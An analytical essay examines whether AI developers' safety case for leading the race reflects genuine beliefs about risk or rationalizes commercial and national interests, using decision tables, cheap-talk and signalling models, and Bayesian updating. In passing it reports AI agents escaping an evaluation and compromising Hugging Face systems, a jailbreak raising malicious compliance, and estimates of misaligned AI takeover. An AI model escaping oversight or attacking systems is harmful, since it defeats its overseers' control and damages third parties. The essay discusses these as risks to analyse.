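# Did safety arguments for leading in AI follow beliefs about risk, or justify racing?

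## The argument for staying ahead and the charge against it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China are some months behind. Several of the people who run the American companies have warned for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but they have kept building it. They usually argue that advanced AI will arrive whatever any one developer does, and that the world is safer if a careful company or a democratic country gets there before less careful rivals. Critics reply that the companies and governments already had commercial or national reasons to seek that lead.

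The lead-based safety argument is that AI is safer if a particular company or country stays ahead of its rivals. People usually measure this lead in months of capability. The Indian business newspaper Mint cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download, many of them Chinese) trail the top closed American ones by 4.4 months. A lead makes AI safer only if its holder accepts a smaller lead in order to do safety work before going further.

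### What the argument needs

The argument for staying ahead starts from the premise that someone will build advanced AI anyway. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that stopping artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans) forever was neither possible nor desirable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The premise need not be literally true, as long as one developer's abstention would delay advanced AI very little. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the general outlook behind the premise. He holds that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find worthwhile to build.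 If he is right, a developer worried about AI might do more good by pressing for regulation than by trying to lead.

The argument for staying ahead also depends on a leader being able to influence how AI turns out. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives one reason to think a leader can. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models, so safety researchers need access to such models. This supports being close to the frontier more than it supports being first, since a company a few months behind could presumably do much of the same research.

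The case for being first rests more on imitation. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors then copy them. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He denies that "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the mechanism works to some extent for a company that is not leading, but better for one that is. He grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is the main drawback to weigh against the benefits.

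People outside the companies have made related arguments. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that today's leading companies may find it easier to coordinate on safety than whichever companies or states would replace them if they slowed down. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four ways to reduce risk, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. It concedes that such projects are highly controversial, and that readers worried about existential risk often assume they do net harm.

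The argument also requires the leader to be more careful than its rivals. The most specific evidence offered for this compares countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompting trick for getting round a model's refusals), against 8% for American reference models. These figures measure disclosure and resistance to misuse, and are much weaker evidence about which developer would keep control of a system far more capable than today's.

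Some evidence points the other way. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* mentions a report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has set up a team for alignment and preparedness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

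Last, the argument requires the leader to give up some of its lead for safety. If a careful company arrives first after cutting the same corners as everyone else, little has changed except who built the system. OpenAI made a promise of this general kind early. The 2023 statement refers to a clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping other organizations with safety "instead of racing with them" in the late stages of AGI development. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check this premise against companies' conduct more directly than the others, and it requires developers to give up the most.

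### A careful company and a democratic country

In the company version of the argument, the rival is another developer, and the feared outcome is an accident or misuse that better practice would have prevented. In the national version, the rival is a country, which adds the fear that an authoritarian government could use even a perfectly working AI for surveillance at home or military advantage abroad. OpenAI warned of both dangers in 2023, writing that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too.

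Anthropic makes the national case at length. It estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To secure that lead, it wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most of the case concerns repression, military power and who writes the rules, but part of it concerns the safety of the systems themselves. Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs catch up, developers in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In its view, a wide lead would remove that pressure and improve the prospects for talks with China on safety.

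The two versions can conflict, because a company that slows down to do safety work gives up some of its country's lead as well as its own. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei accepts this limit on how far democracies can slow. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes holding China back at the same time by restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, strengthening protection against model theft and acting against unauthorized distillation.

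A column in the Indian press, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, presses on this point with the help of a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The model has two players and four parameters:

- the gap in capability between them,
- the size of the winner's advantage,
- the cost of losing control of the technology, which may exceed the value of winning, and
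- uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all.

Depending on the model's values, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes the last of these. By the column's account, that situation ends in the model when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, but a smaller supply of chips does not end it. If that result holds up, the laggard's beliefs about risk matter at least as much as what it can build.

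Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes the national premise as vague. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination when energy, manufacturing, alliances and logistics also matter.

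### How support for a lead should depend on the risk

Whether people think a lead in AI is worth having depends mostly on their beliefs about alignment difficulty and takeoff speed. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Takeoff speed is how fast AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

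In 2023 Anthropic divided the range of possible alignment difficulty into three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the remaining dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but avoidable with a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In pessimistic scenarios, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced systems. Anthropic said its techniques would matter most in intermediate scenarios. In pessimistic ones, its job would be to gather evidence and sound the alarm, and in a "near-pessimistic" scenario the response could include halting AI progress while safety research continued.

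It qualified this by saying that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Good behaviour by current models is therefore weaker evidence of an optimistic world than it seems. Training a larger model is fairly harmless in an optimistic world but reckless in a pessimistic one, and a developer has to decide whether to do it before knowing which world it is in.

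Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer is deciding whether to join a race. Joining gives a 20% chance of changing the leader from a less careful rival to the careful developer. Catastrophe is 15% likely if the careful developer leads and 30% likely if the rival does, so joining reduces the risk by 20% of the 15-point difference, or 3 percentage points. But another strong competitor also speeds everyone up, which leaves less time for safety work whoever leads. Joining reduces risk overall only if the added speed adds less than 3 points of risk.

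In symbols, joining pays when p × (R − r) > c, where p is the chance of changing who leads, R the risk under the rival, r the risk under the careful developer and c the risk added by speed. Keeping p at 20% and changing only the difficulty of alignment gives this:

| Alignment (illustrative) | Risk under careful leader | Risk under rival | Risk removed by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2% | 0.2 points |
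| Middling | 15% | 30% | 3 points |
| Very hard | 85% | 90% | 1 point |

A careful developer's lead improves safety most when alignment is moderately difficult. If alignment is easy, a rival will probably manage it too, and if it is nearly impossible, the careful developer will probably fail as well. Support for a lead on safety grounds should therefore be strongest among people who think alignment is moderately difficult, and weaker the closer their estimate is to either extreme.

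The danger added by speed also depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, moving faster adds little danger, so the decision to join the race hardly matters for safety and can rest on other reasons. If alignment is very hard, the world probably needs time most, either to find a better method or to agree on a halt, so joining is likely to do more harm and bring less benefit.

The result is also sensitive to the premises, even if everyone is right about alignment. If joining has only a 5% chance of changing who leads, the gain in the middling case falls from 3 points to 0.75. If instead the careful developer takes the lead but refuses to give up any of it for safety, so its risk is 27% rather than 15%, the gain falls to 0.6.

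The national version of the argument only partly follows the same curve. The danger that a hostile government will use obedient AI for its own ends is greatest when alignment is easy, because then every government can have obedient AI. Someone who grows more optimistic about alignment could therefore consistently care more about which country leads. When alignment is very hard, the national case weakens along with the company one. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

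Some critics within the AI safety community hold that no entry in the table justifies joining the race. They think it is wrong to race to build something with a substantial chance of killing everyone, even if a rival would do it worse, much as murder is wrong even if someone else would otherwise commit it. Others object that the calculation leaves out the option of using the same money and influence to persuade governments to stop all the developers at once.

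### Why takeoff speed cuts both ways

Suppose one company is three months ahead. If AI improves at a steady, moderate pace, three months might separate one product release from the next, and a rival can catch up later. In a fast takeoff, the same three months could separate a roughly human-level system from one far beyond it. Which company leads at that point could determine much of what follows, so even a small lead looks worth having to people who expect a fast takeoff.

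A fast takeoff also makes a lead hard to use. With a three-month lead, safety researchers would have three months to study systems that were changing every week, and a developer that paused for the full three months would end up level with its rival. A slow takeoff gives the leader more time to learn from each generation of systems, but also gives competitors more time to catch up.

OpenAI's position in 2023 depended on this trade-off. The company wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. It also wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that the safest combination was short timelines with slow takeoff, meaning AGI that arrives soon and then improves gradually. This is a safety argument for moving quickly now, based partly on the idea that an early arrival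 leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could drive a sudden jump once somebody finds the right method.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that, in the abstract, a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better than a slow takeoff soon, because it gives just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. The case for haste therefore holds only if a slow takeoff is more likely when AGI comes early, and if the greater chance of one outweighs the preparation time lost.

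In a 2026 response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay by Amodei, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated how much a lead would reduce the risk of AI takeover. He put the overall chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%, and at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considered an optimistic assumption for Anthropic. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, though he gave no figure and did not expect such a lead to occur.

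These are one researcher's judgments, and the difference between 20 and 40 doesn't measure the value of three months, because the two estimates differ in more than the length of the lead. But the size of the lead still matters. A person with Greenblatt's views can prefer that Anthropic be ahead and also think that a lead of a few months leaves the danger very high. He named two further obstacles to using a lead. Once AI systems fully automate AI research, progress might be so fast that cutting the computing power behind it by a factor of five or ten would gain little calendar time. And in his view, AI companies' security is weak enough that the most capable adversaries could easily steal the leading model, which would leave neither side with much of a lead.

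### The charge

People who agree on little else charge that all this reasoning serves other interests. These critics themselves gain money, power or standing if others accept their account.

Critics who take catastrophic risk seriously made the charge early. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing an excellent statement on climate change, in which the company says it has consulted the leading activists and will do everything they ask once climate change starts to be a real threat. Others in this camp go further and argue that a company that believed its own warnings would openly ask governments to stop everyone, including itself. They say the failure to ask suggests that closeness to money and power has distorted the company's judgment. These critics have no product that benefits if the labs lose,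 but they do have standing in a community that has long argued over whether to work with the labs or against them, and many of them want a halt for independent reasons.

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, puts less weight on motive. He objects that Amodei's call for pacing (slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development) comes from the company that is currently winning, as it prepares to sell shares to the public. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he thinks the industry should not police itself either way. Karpf's own stake is mostly his reputation as a long-standing critic.

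Two of the experts interviewed by Tom's Hardware also think the concern is both real and convenient. Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks company views on safety are "very genuinely held", but warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". He points out that the companies have little protection against cheaper competitors. His institute campaigns against concentrated corporate power, so the warning fits its agenda. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the request for pacing suspicious because Chinese open-weight models are undercutting American ones on price. She attributes the request to both safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

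David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI official, prefers the term regulatory capture, the process by which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. According to Global Times, he told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motive for a slowdown was purely altruistic. Sacks was attacking the call to slow down, and the administration he had served wanted the United States to keep its lead by moving fast. President Trump summed up the policy, in a line Mint quotes, as "Whoever wins AI wins." A critic like Sacks can accuse the companies of bad faith and still accept the argument that the United States should stay ahead. He has a political stake in that policy, and as a technology investor he has reason to prefer light rules.

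Chinese state media attack both the slowdown and the demand for chip controls. Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, presents the first as a way to keep market dominance and the second as a way to keep American hegemony. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners want to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers and move from racing to setting the rules. Liu Dian of Fudan University made the more testable point that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while later entrants struggle, which would slow competitors more than leaders. China has a stake in the dispute because export controls are aimed at it and its developers of open-weight models have customers to lose.

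Market analysts reach a similar but less political conclusion. PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors, described the safety appeals of OpenAI, Anthropic and others as "tactical market strategies", according to Mint. The newspaper adds that dramatic hints of power help support high valuations. PitchBook also argues that outside audits, slower development and complex rules could keep out open-weight start-ups that are unable to comply. It has an interest in being useful to investors, who care more about how a statement will affect prices than about whether the speaker believes it.

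Most of these charges date from the argument over pacing in 2026 and concern the company version. Palladium, a magazine of political essays, had already published a detailed attack on the national version in 2024. According to that essay, the labs had moved from talking about benefits for all humanity to talking about a zero-sum contest with China out of some mixture of wanting to keep their development unencumbered, gain an advantage in the domestic market, or profit from geopolitical conflict. The essay also warns that such talk could bring about the race it describes, since a Chinese government that believed it would have every reason to catch up by any means available. Yet it treats the early writings of Amodei and of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as showing a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all. Its plainest claim about profit is about investors, and about companies whose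 sales benefit from the threat of conflict.

The charge covers several accusations, each of which needs its own evidence. PitchBook and Global Times doubt that the safety motive is real. Von Thun and Loke think it is real and also profitable, while Karpf thinks the motive hardly matters. Even if true, none of these claims would show that a lead is useless for safety. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, surveys readings of Amodei's essay, from a marketing ploy before the share offering to a proposal that is far too weak. He takes the stated worries at face value because, he argues, one can find flaws in the message without rejecting it.

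### The reply that the evidence changed

Defenders answer that the companies changed their positions because the facts changed. Amodei gives the fullest version of this argument in explaining why he came to favour pacing in 2026. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, he says, so an extra year or two would now be worth having. He cites in particular the Hugging Face attack and the way AI has sped up AI research since roughly the summer.

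On this account, his aims stayed the same but time became more valuable. Amodei had already written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Those who make this reply can also cite Anthropic's 2023 statement, published before it had a large business to protect, that its response would depend on what it learned about how difficult alignment is.

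Defenders do not claim that pacing requires great commercial sacrifice. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without their losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. That makes the proposal easier for rivals to accept, but it also means that a company's support for it is, by itself, weak evidence of what the company would give up.

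OpenAI's beliefs about takeoff have changed as well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company stopped expecting AGI to arrive in a single breakthrough and came to expect continuous, incremental improvement. It also adopted a more practical approach to safety, based on experience with existing systems rather than plans for theoretical ones. Continuous progress should make a small lead less decisive and give its holder longer to use it. In 2026, by contrast, Amodei worried about AI that speeds up its own development.

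## What would separate belief from rationalization

At least five explanations fit what AI companies and governments have said about safety and leading in AI, and each predicts something different about what they say privately and how they act. People usually argue as if there were only two, that the companies believe the safety argument for staying ahead or that they use it as cover.

### Five explanations

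If someone's support for leading in AI follows from their beliefs about risk, it should change when their beliefs about takeoff speed, alignment difficulty or rivals change. They should be able to say in advance what would change their mind, and should sometimes reach conclusions that go against their interests. For example, a developer who decides that alignment is easy should no longer want a lead for safety reasons, even if they still want one for commercial reasons.

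**Deliberate pretext** means giving safety reasons that the speaker knows are not the real ones. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, comes close to alleging this in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, where she describes Anthropic as dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. If the safety reasons are a pretext, people should write different things to colleagues than they tell the public, and they should stop giving the safety reasons once those are no longer useful. A pretext is hard to keep up in a large company because so many employees have to join in or be deceived.

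In **motivated reasoning**, a person sincerely believes a convenient conclusion, without noticing that they accepted weaker evidence for it than they otherwise would. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the psychological research and distinguished wanting to be accurate from wanting a particular answer. She argued that people who want a particular answer try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memories for supporting facts, and finding some makes them feel objective. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall her successes more readily than her failures, without realizing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

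Kunda stressed that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong. Motivated reasoning should therefore have the most influence where there is little evidence, and there is very little about how hard it will be to align systems that nobody has built yet. One sign of motivated reasoning would be uneven scrutiny, such as a company demanding strong proof that its own next model is dangerous but accepting weak evidence that a rival is careless. Another would be changing the stated reasons more readily than the conclusion.

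Kunda also describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned this before seeing the evidence. By analogy, a company that publishes its stopping conditions before it trains a model is more likely to reason well than one that explains itself afterwards, and outsiders can check its decisions against those conditions.

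In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that some researchers have found that even expert scientists evaluate evidence in ways that favor conclusions they find exciting. He adds that people may see this bias only in those who disagree with them, which applies to the companies' critics too.

Some insiders admit that their work or financial interests may bias them. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected rapid and momentous AI progress but conceded that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the company, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He still recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares at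 all, since he could lose a great deal of money if his own work showed that further training was unsafe.

**Selection** happens when investors fund, companies hire and audiences listen to people who already hold a convenient belief. It can happen even if nobody reasons badly. If 1,000 researchers weigh the same evidence honestly, 300 might conclude that a careful company should try to lead, and 700 that it should not. A company that recruits 100 of the 300 will have a staff that sincerely and completely agrees. It could have recruited an equally unanimous staff if the split had been 100 to 900, so their agreement shows very little about the strength of the evidence.

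**Competitive constraint** means that a developer sincerely believes everyone should go more slowly but cannot act on that belief alone. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that a company has to stay at the frontier to remain relevant to any conversation, particularly if it lacks the market value of a technology giant. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as having little slack, since they have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models that open-source developers then imitate. If constraint is the explanation, we should expect a company to press for rules that bind everyone and to slow down when its rivals do. Until then, it will behave much like a company that doesn't care about the risk. It did help create the constraint, though, by choosing to enter the race.

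Rationalization here means giving safety reasons for a course one would have taken without them. It includes both pretext and motivated reasoning. Selection can have the same effect on a whole industry even if no individual is rationalizing.

### What talk can reveal

Most of the public record is what economists call cheap talk, statements that people can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. How much of it to believe depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk should be ignored and the assumption that it generally works well.

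In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects both. They showed that the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

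In a simple case, the danger of a new model is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the company knows the number. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 0.1 looser. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rules and what it wants.

In the most informative equilibrium, the company has only two credible messages: "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The regulator sets strictness to the average of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like a strictness of 0.6, midway between the two, so it gains nothing by misreporting. For a gap of *b*, the dividing line is ½ + 2*b*, and once the gap reaches 0.25, no message is credible.

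The direction of the gap also matters. A company that wants looser rules than the regulator does warns only when the danger is high, so its warnings are informative and its reassurances much less so. If it wants rules 0.1 stricter, perhaps because they would burden its competitors, the dividing line drops to 0.3 and it will issue warnings at most levels of danger. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture amounts to a claim that the company wants stricter rules than the regulator does. Two people can therefore reasonably give the same warning from Anthropic different weight because they disagree about which rules the company would profit from.

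### When an expensive act is informative

Actions can reveal more than talk, but only if they cost some people more than others. In the example in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to them and which are worth 2, but education can signal the difference because it costs the less productive applicants twice as much.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive applicant spends 0.75 to get that education and nets 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. A less productive applicant would spend 1.5 and net only 0.5, so they don't get it. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though education makes nobody more productive in this model. If employers require only 0.8 units, less productive applicants also gain by getting the education,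 so everyone gets it and employers can't tell the groups apart. The signal works only if the requirement is between 1 and 2 units.

A company's decision to delay a model should be compared with what an unconcerned company would have done. The delay is evidence that the company feared an accident only if it had no ordinary commercial purpose, because an unconcerned company would then have lost sales and gained nothing by waiting. Ordinary purposes are easy to find. Buhai (2025) describes a common pattern among AI developers of long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional changes of architecture, and analyses it as an economic choice about timing. A quiet few months might mean caution, or the company might have had nothing good enough to release.

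Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts Spence's kind of signal with "burned money", spending that costs the same whatever the sender privately knows. Such spending can still reveal something if a sincere sender gains more from being believed than an insincere one does. But the size of a safety budget does not by itself prove sincerity.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It distinguishes four kinds of costly signal:

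- Tying hands: making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would be damaging to break.
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example to build testing facilities.
- Installment costs: paying over time, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into more interpretable models.

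Tying hands with a public promise works only if somebody punishes the company for breaking it. Reducible costs are probably weak evidence of motive because the spending may pay for itself. A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue, and Anthropic may have given up revenue this way with its chatbot Claude. CSET also cautions that not all signals are intentional, but unintentional ones can be just as useful as evidence. An act that a company never publicized may be more convincing than one it announced.

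Even a good signal of a state's intentions may not predict its later behavior. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. An aggressive state might make heavy sacrifices now for a large enough eventual gain, then break its word once it had secured that gain. A sincere state might also change, because new officials take over or because power alters what the existing ones want.

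They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, which makes it harder for governments in particular to tie their hands. They are more hopeful about cases where the adversary is unsure that AI would confer such power at all, because it then needs less reassurance. The same two difficulties apply to companies. A developer's restraint when it was small and had little to gain from a release is only limited evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead.

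### Adding up the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under tracking ÷ its probability under rationalization)

Suppose the odds are even that an AI company's safety argument for leading reflects belief rather than rationalization, and the company then does three things. Its chief executive gives a speech about catastrophic risk and the need for careful developers to lead. The company delays a finished model for several months, at some cost. Later it drops its original reason for wanting to lead but still wants to, for a new reason. The probabilities here are invented.

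| Evidence | Probability under tracking | Probability under rationalization | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Speech | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| Costly delay | 30% | 10% | 3 | 3.17 to 1 | 76% |
| New reason, same conclusion | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |

The speech is very weak evidence of sincerity because a company would give it whether or not it was sincere. The delay is stronger evidence. Most sincere companies in the example never delay a model for months, but insincere ones do so even less often.

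The change of reason cancels most of the gain from the delay. Reasonable people are likely to disagree most about how to weigh it. New evidence can defeat one reason for a policy and supply a better one, and a person who thinks this happens often might put the probability of such a change under tracking at 40%. That would make the ratio 0.8 and the final chance of tracking 72%. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics is about numbers like this one, and it would help if they argued about them directly.

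The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the company writes a blog post about its delay and a think tank then praises it. A defender who treats the delay, the post and the praise as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 3, multiplies the odds by 27 and ends at 92%. But once the delay has happened, the post and the praise were likely whatever the motive, so their ratios are close to 1. A critic can make the same mistake with five news articles about one change of reason. Multiplying by 0.4 five times brings the chance of tracking down to about 3%, even though the company's behaviour is the same in both cases. The ratio for each new item should compare how probable it was under each explanation, given everything already counted.

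People also start from different odds. Given the evidence in the table, a defender who started at 4 to 1 for tracking ends at 84%, and a critic who started at 4 to 1 against ends at 24%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed roughly that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to move the other, on average, closer to where they themselves started. So when both sides call for more disclosure, confident that it will vindicate them, their confidence is not evidence of what it will show.

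### Why motive does not settle truth

Even if critics proved that a company's safety argument was pure pretext, the world could still be safer with that company ahead. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Anyone can examine the argument's premises without knowing why a chief executive raised them. The opposite mistake, accepting an argument because the person making it is sincere, is just as common. A chief executive who sincerely worries about AI may still be wrong about whether to build it.

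Motive matters when listeners can't check a claim themselves. Suppose a company reports that its new model passed its internal safety tests. A neutral tester might report a pass 95% of the time when the model is safe and 10% of the time when it isn't, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If commercial pressure raises the second figure to 60%, the ratio drops to about 1.6, and the report is still evidence that the model is safe, but much weaker evidence. The same applies to claims about how far behind a rival is, or how much revenue a company has given up for safety, unless outsiders can check them.

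People are more likely to believe a statement that hurts the speaker. A company's warnings about AI may not deserve that extra trust, since they can also attract investors.

Motive matters even for arguments that anyone can inspect, because it affects which arguments get written. A company with a large policy staff will find and publish the best arguments for its position but has little reason to look for the best replies. If a reader sees five good arguments for leading in AI and one against, part of the imbalance may come from who paid for the writing. The reader can correct for this by looking harder for replies.

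### The tests

Five kinds of evidence help to tell the explanations apart.

| Test | Would count against tracking | Would count against rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | The reasons for a lead keep changing while support for it never falls | Support falls after new evidence, against the speaker's stake |
| Public and private statements | Internal records give other reasons, or dismiss the risks | Internal records show the same fears, and show them changing decisions |
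| Spending the lead | A developer with a real lead gives up none of it, or drops its promises when they begin to bind | A developer repeatedly accepts losses with no plausible commercial return |
| Policy requests | It seeks rules that burden rivals and opposes those that would bind itself | It supports enforceable rules that cost it at least as much as its rivals |
| People with less at stake | Informed people without a stake mostly reject the argument | They reach the same conclusion from the same evidence |

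Most of these results help distinguish between some explanations but not others. To use invented numbers again, an internal memo that repeats the public safety case might be 90% likely under tracking, 10% under pretext and 85% under motivated reasoning. The memo would then be strong evidence for tracking over pretext, but it would barely separate tracking from motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner believes what they write. Records of how a decision was made are more useful, because they can show whether anyone asked for opposing evidence.

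The absence of evidence also matters if one explanation made that evidence likely to exist. Axios reported on an assessment of AI companies' safety practices, which found that their leaders' talk of existential risk "has not yet translated" into quantitative safety plans. The lack of such plans is somewhat surprising if fear of that risk drives the companies' decisions, but it is only modest evidence of rationalization, because it may be that nobody yet knows how to write one.

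Governments need slightly different tests. A government that says it wants a safe lead can't use competition between domestic companies as an excuse, because it can impose the same rules on every developer in its territory. It can still argue that foreign rivals constrain it, and the fair test of that argument is whether it seeks agreements with them. Elections also replace the people in charge, so policy may change after an election without anybody having changed their mind.

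### Explanations that look alike from outside

Selection and tracking are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Both predict that people inside a company will be sincere, give coherent reasons and write the same things in private as in public. The evidence that could distinguish them is mostly about people who aren't at the company: those who turned down a job, failed to raise money for a more cautious company or left when they came to disagree. Outsiders would also need to know what employees thought before they joined and how often people with other views applied. Even if a company's official position moves with the evidence, the cause may be that its staff changed, not that anyone changed their mind. Both explanations can also be true at once, if each employee follows the evidence and the company hires only those whose conclusions suit it.

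Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from following the evidence when the evidence happens to favor a convenient conclusion. Psychologists faced a similar problem. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every supposed finding of motivated reasoning as the result of people's prior beliefs, and that some theorists thought the dispute could not be settled. She wanted researchers to study how people reach conclusions as well as the conclusions themselves, but with AI companies, outsiders mostly see the conclusions.

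While the race is close, a developer's conduct doesn't show whether competition is a real constraint or a pretext. A developer that wants to slow down but would fall behind if it did will release models on the same schedule as one that never meant to slow down. The two should behave differently once they have enough of a lead to slow down and stay ahead, or when rivals or governments offer a deal that would bind everyone.

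## How developers' public reasons changed over time

Since 2015, OpenAI has publicly explained why it builds advanced AI, and Anthropic has done so at length since 2023. The first test is whether the companies changed the course they recommended when their beliefs about risk changed, or kept recommending the same course for new reasons.

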